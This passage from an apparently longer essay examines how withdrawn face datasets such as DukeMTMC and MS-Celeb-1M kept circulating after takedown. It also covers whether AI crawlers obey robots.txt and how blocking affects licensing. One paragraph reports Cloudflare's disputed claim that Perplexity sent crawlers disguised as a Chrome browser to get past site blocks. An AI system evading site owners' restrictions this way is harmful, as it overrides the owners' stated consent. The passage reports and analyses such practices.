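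Critical reports by the researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, and then in the press, led to the withdrawal of both datasets in 2019. By then, researchers in several countries had downloaded the Duke dataset. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) reported that Chinese researchers accounted for 143 of its verified citations, or 47.8 percent.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) tracked the use of datasets after their creators withdrew them. From a list of 54 face and person datasets, they chose the two most cited of those that had been retracted, along with Labeled Faces in the Wild, which was still available. They listed the datasets and trained models that others had derived from each, then collected the papers citing any of them. Because a paper can cite a dataset without using it, Peng read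 a sample of about 20 percent of the papers and recorded which ones used the data.

| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,393 | 1,404 |
| Papers in the sample | 275 | 276 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 114 | 179 |
| Uses in sampled papers published in 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| Derived datasets still available, with original images | 2 | 5 |
| Online repositories of trained models still available | 0 | 20 |

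Multiplying the 2020 row by five gives very roughly 365 uses of the Duke data and 270 of Microsoft's in the first full year after withdrawal. Peng and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds because they kept finding derivatives that weren't on their list. They mostly did not study use outside published research, which is where deployers would use the data. The counts also don't show how many papers would have used the data without the withdrawals, so the withdrawals may have reduced use even though it continued.

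The copies kept circulating mainly because other researchers had repackaged the data. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same three researchers found 135 papers that used Duke's data after the takedown, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. Duke's license allowed anyone to share and adapt the data for noncommercial purposes, so the people repackaging it needed no further permission. Microsoft's license forbade redistribution, but the original was still on a file-sharing network and on Archive.org. Of 21 repositories with models trained on the Microsoft data, 18 carried commercial licenses.

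The creators also gave researchers little reason to stop. Microsoft told the press that it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over", which doesn't seem to warn against using the data. The Duke researcher apologized in the student newspaper, but the dataset's own page simply went offline. Some of the field's best conferences kept accepting papers that used the data.

Later sources suggest that researchers kept using withdrawn datasets. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) describes DukeMTMC as one of the two most used datasets in the work it covers, and chose it partly because its wide use allows fair comparison between methods. Researchers have a strong reason to keep using a withdrawn benchmark, because without it they can't show that a new method beats the old ones. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge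 Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) reports results on three Duke-derived datasets right after noting that their creators had abandoned them over privacy. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) points out that MS-Celeb-1M and other face collections can still be in use because people frequently redistribute them. Kayser-Bril found in *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online* that a University of North Carolina Wilmington professor's collection of about 10,000 pictures of trans people, taken from their YouTube videos, was still online years after its supposed removal.

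Some researchers, however, clearly do treat withdrawal as a reason to stop using a dataset. *Instruct-ReID* (2023), a benchmark for the same pedestrian-matching task, says that its makers checked every dataset and used none that had been withdrawn. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, down from the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found, though the two searches used different methods, so some of the drop may not be real. More researchers might stop if they knew about withdrawals. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that there is no standard process for withdrawing a dataset, and that creators often neither explain the withdrawal nor tell people not to use the data. Websites where people look for benchmarks could add a warning label with little effort,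 as Papers with Code did for Tiny Images, another withdrawn dataset.

Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who study the politics of training data, object that withdrawing a dataset after it has shaped systems in everyday use also stops outsiders from examining what those systems learned. Giving auditors limited access would address this problem, but someone would have to look after the data, and a university that has just had a scandal may prefer to delete everything.

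### Who obeys a crawler block

The simulated data strikes described earlier assumed that people could withdraw their data after it was collected. Website owners, including universities, try to prevent collection by using robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers not to visit their sites.

In *Consent in Crisis*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind widely used training datasets. According to the summary in *terms.txt* (2026), there were almost no restrictions on AI crawlers in April 2023, but by April 2024 they covered more than 5 percent of all the tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in those datasets, and more than a quarter of the tokens from the best-maintained sites. Owners restricted OpenAI's crawlers most often. According to research reviewed in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), the growth in restrictions then slowed, and a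 small but growing number of sites began to invite AI crawlers explicitly.

Whether crawlers comply with robots.txt depends on what they are for. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Taein Kim and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt files on Duke University websites and tracked 130 self-declared bots in the server logs for 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including the crawlers behind AI search products, rarely checked the file at all. Other work is more reassuring about the largest companies. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found moderate compliance by AI bots, with some violations by impostors using a known crawler's name, and another that found that the major AI crawlers generally respect the file.

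These findings are compatible. A large developer that collects pages for training has a reputation to protect, and Fan and colleagues' experiments with small models suggest that its models lose little general knowledge if it obeys crawling restrictions. A search product that fetches a page to answer somebody's question has no good substitute for that page. This pattern fits the decision rule for public requests, which predicts that companies comply most readily when they lose least by doing so.

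Site owners can also enforce their wishes by blocking a crawler, either on their own servers or through a company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic between many websites and their visitors. Blocking fails if the crawler can pass as an ordinary visitor. In August 2025 Cloudflare said that Perplexity, an AI search company, had responded to blocks by sending crawlers disguised as a Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed this. If Cloudflare was right, Perplexity got around the blocks much as immigration agents did when they switched codes to query Washington's driver records.

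The law gives website owners limited help in keeping crawlers out. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York rejected Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had illegally circumvented the publisher's robots.txt files, comparing such a file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

Blocking crawlers is a particular problem for universities because their libraries run open repositories so that anyone can read their research, and aggressive filters turn away some of those readers too. But AI bots were slowing down or crashing many of these repositories in 2025, so some had to filter anyway. Google uses the same crawler for its ordinary search results and the AI summaries above them, so any site that blocks it, including a university's, disappears from both. Academics also can't block crawlers from much of their own writing, because publishers control it. In 2024 Taylor & Francis, a large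 academic publisher, sold Microsoft access to its content for an initial payment of about $10 million, and some of its authors learned of the deal from the news.

### Whether blocking got anyone paid

Some sites have sold licenses, but it is hard to credit robots.txt for them. Reddit signed its deal with Google early in 2024 and tightened its blocks on other crawlers that summer, so the blocks protected an agreement it already had. The New York Times blocked OpenAI's crawler in August 2023, sued OpenAI that December, and licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025. It might have got that license without the block, because it had a famous archive and a lawsuit, which small sites lack.

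In 2025, Cloudflare launched a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page. It also announced that it would add lines to the robots.txt files it manages for customers, stating separately whether each site allows search, AI answers and training. *terms.txt* argues that people are using robots.txt, which signals preferences, as if it were a licensing system. One sign of this is that sites name OpenAI's crawler more often than any other, both to forbid it and to explicitly allow it.

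No AI company is publicly known to have withdrawn or redesigned a product because websites blocked its crawler. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that 60 percent of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with about 9 percent of sites known for misinformation. If developers comply with these blocks, the text that remains freely available may get a little worse, which would also affect people who use the resulting models.

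### Before and after the copy

A pledge applies only to the university that makes it, a withdrawal can't recall copies, and a block works only if the crawler obeys it or the server recognizes a crawler that doesn't. Timing matters for all three and explains some of the exceptions. UCLA's reversal held because the university had not yet installed anything, while Elgin decided after signing a contract that left Flock in control of the cameras. A block covers only future visits, so blocking AI crawlers in 2024 did not affect the copies of a site that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had been making for years.

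Some researchers now explain the limits of withdrawal in their consent forms. *HABIT* (2026), a video dataset for training robots, promises its roughly ten participants that if they ask to withdraw before release, the team will delete all their footage, including backups. If they ask after release, the team will remove the footage from the copies it controls within fourteen business days, but it tells them in advance that it cannot recall copies others have already downloaded.
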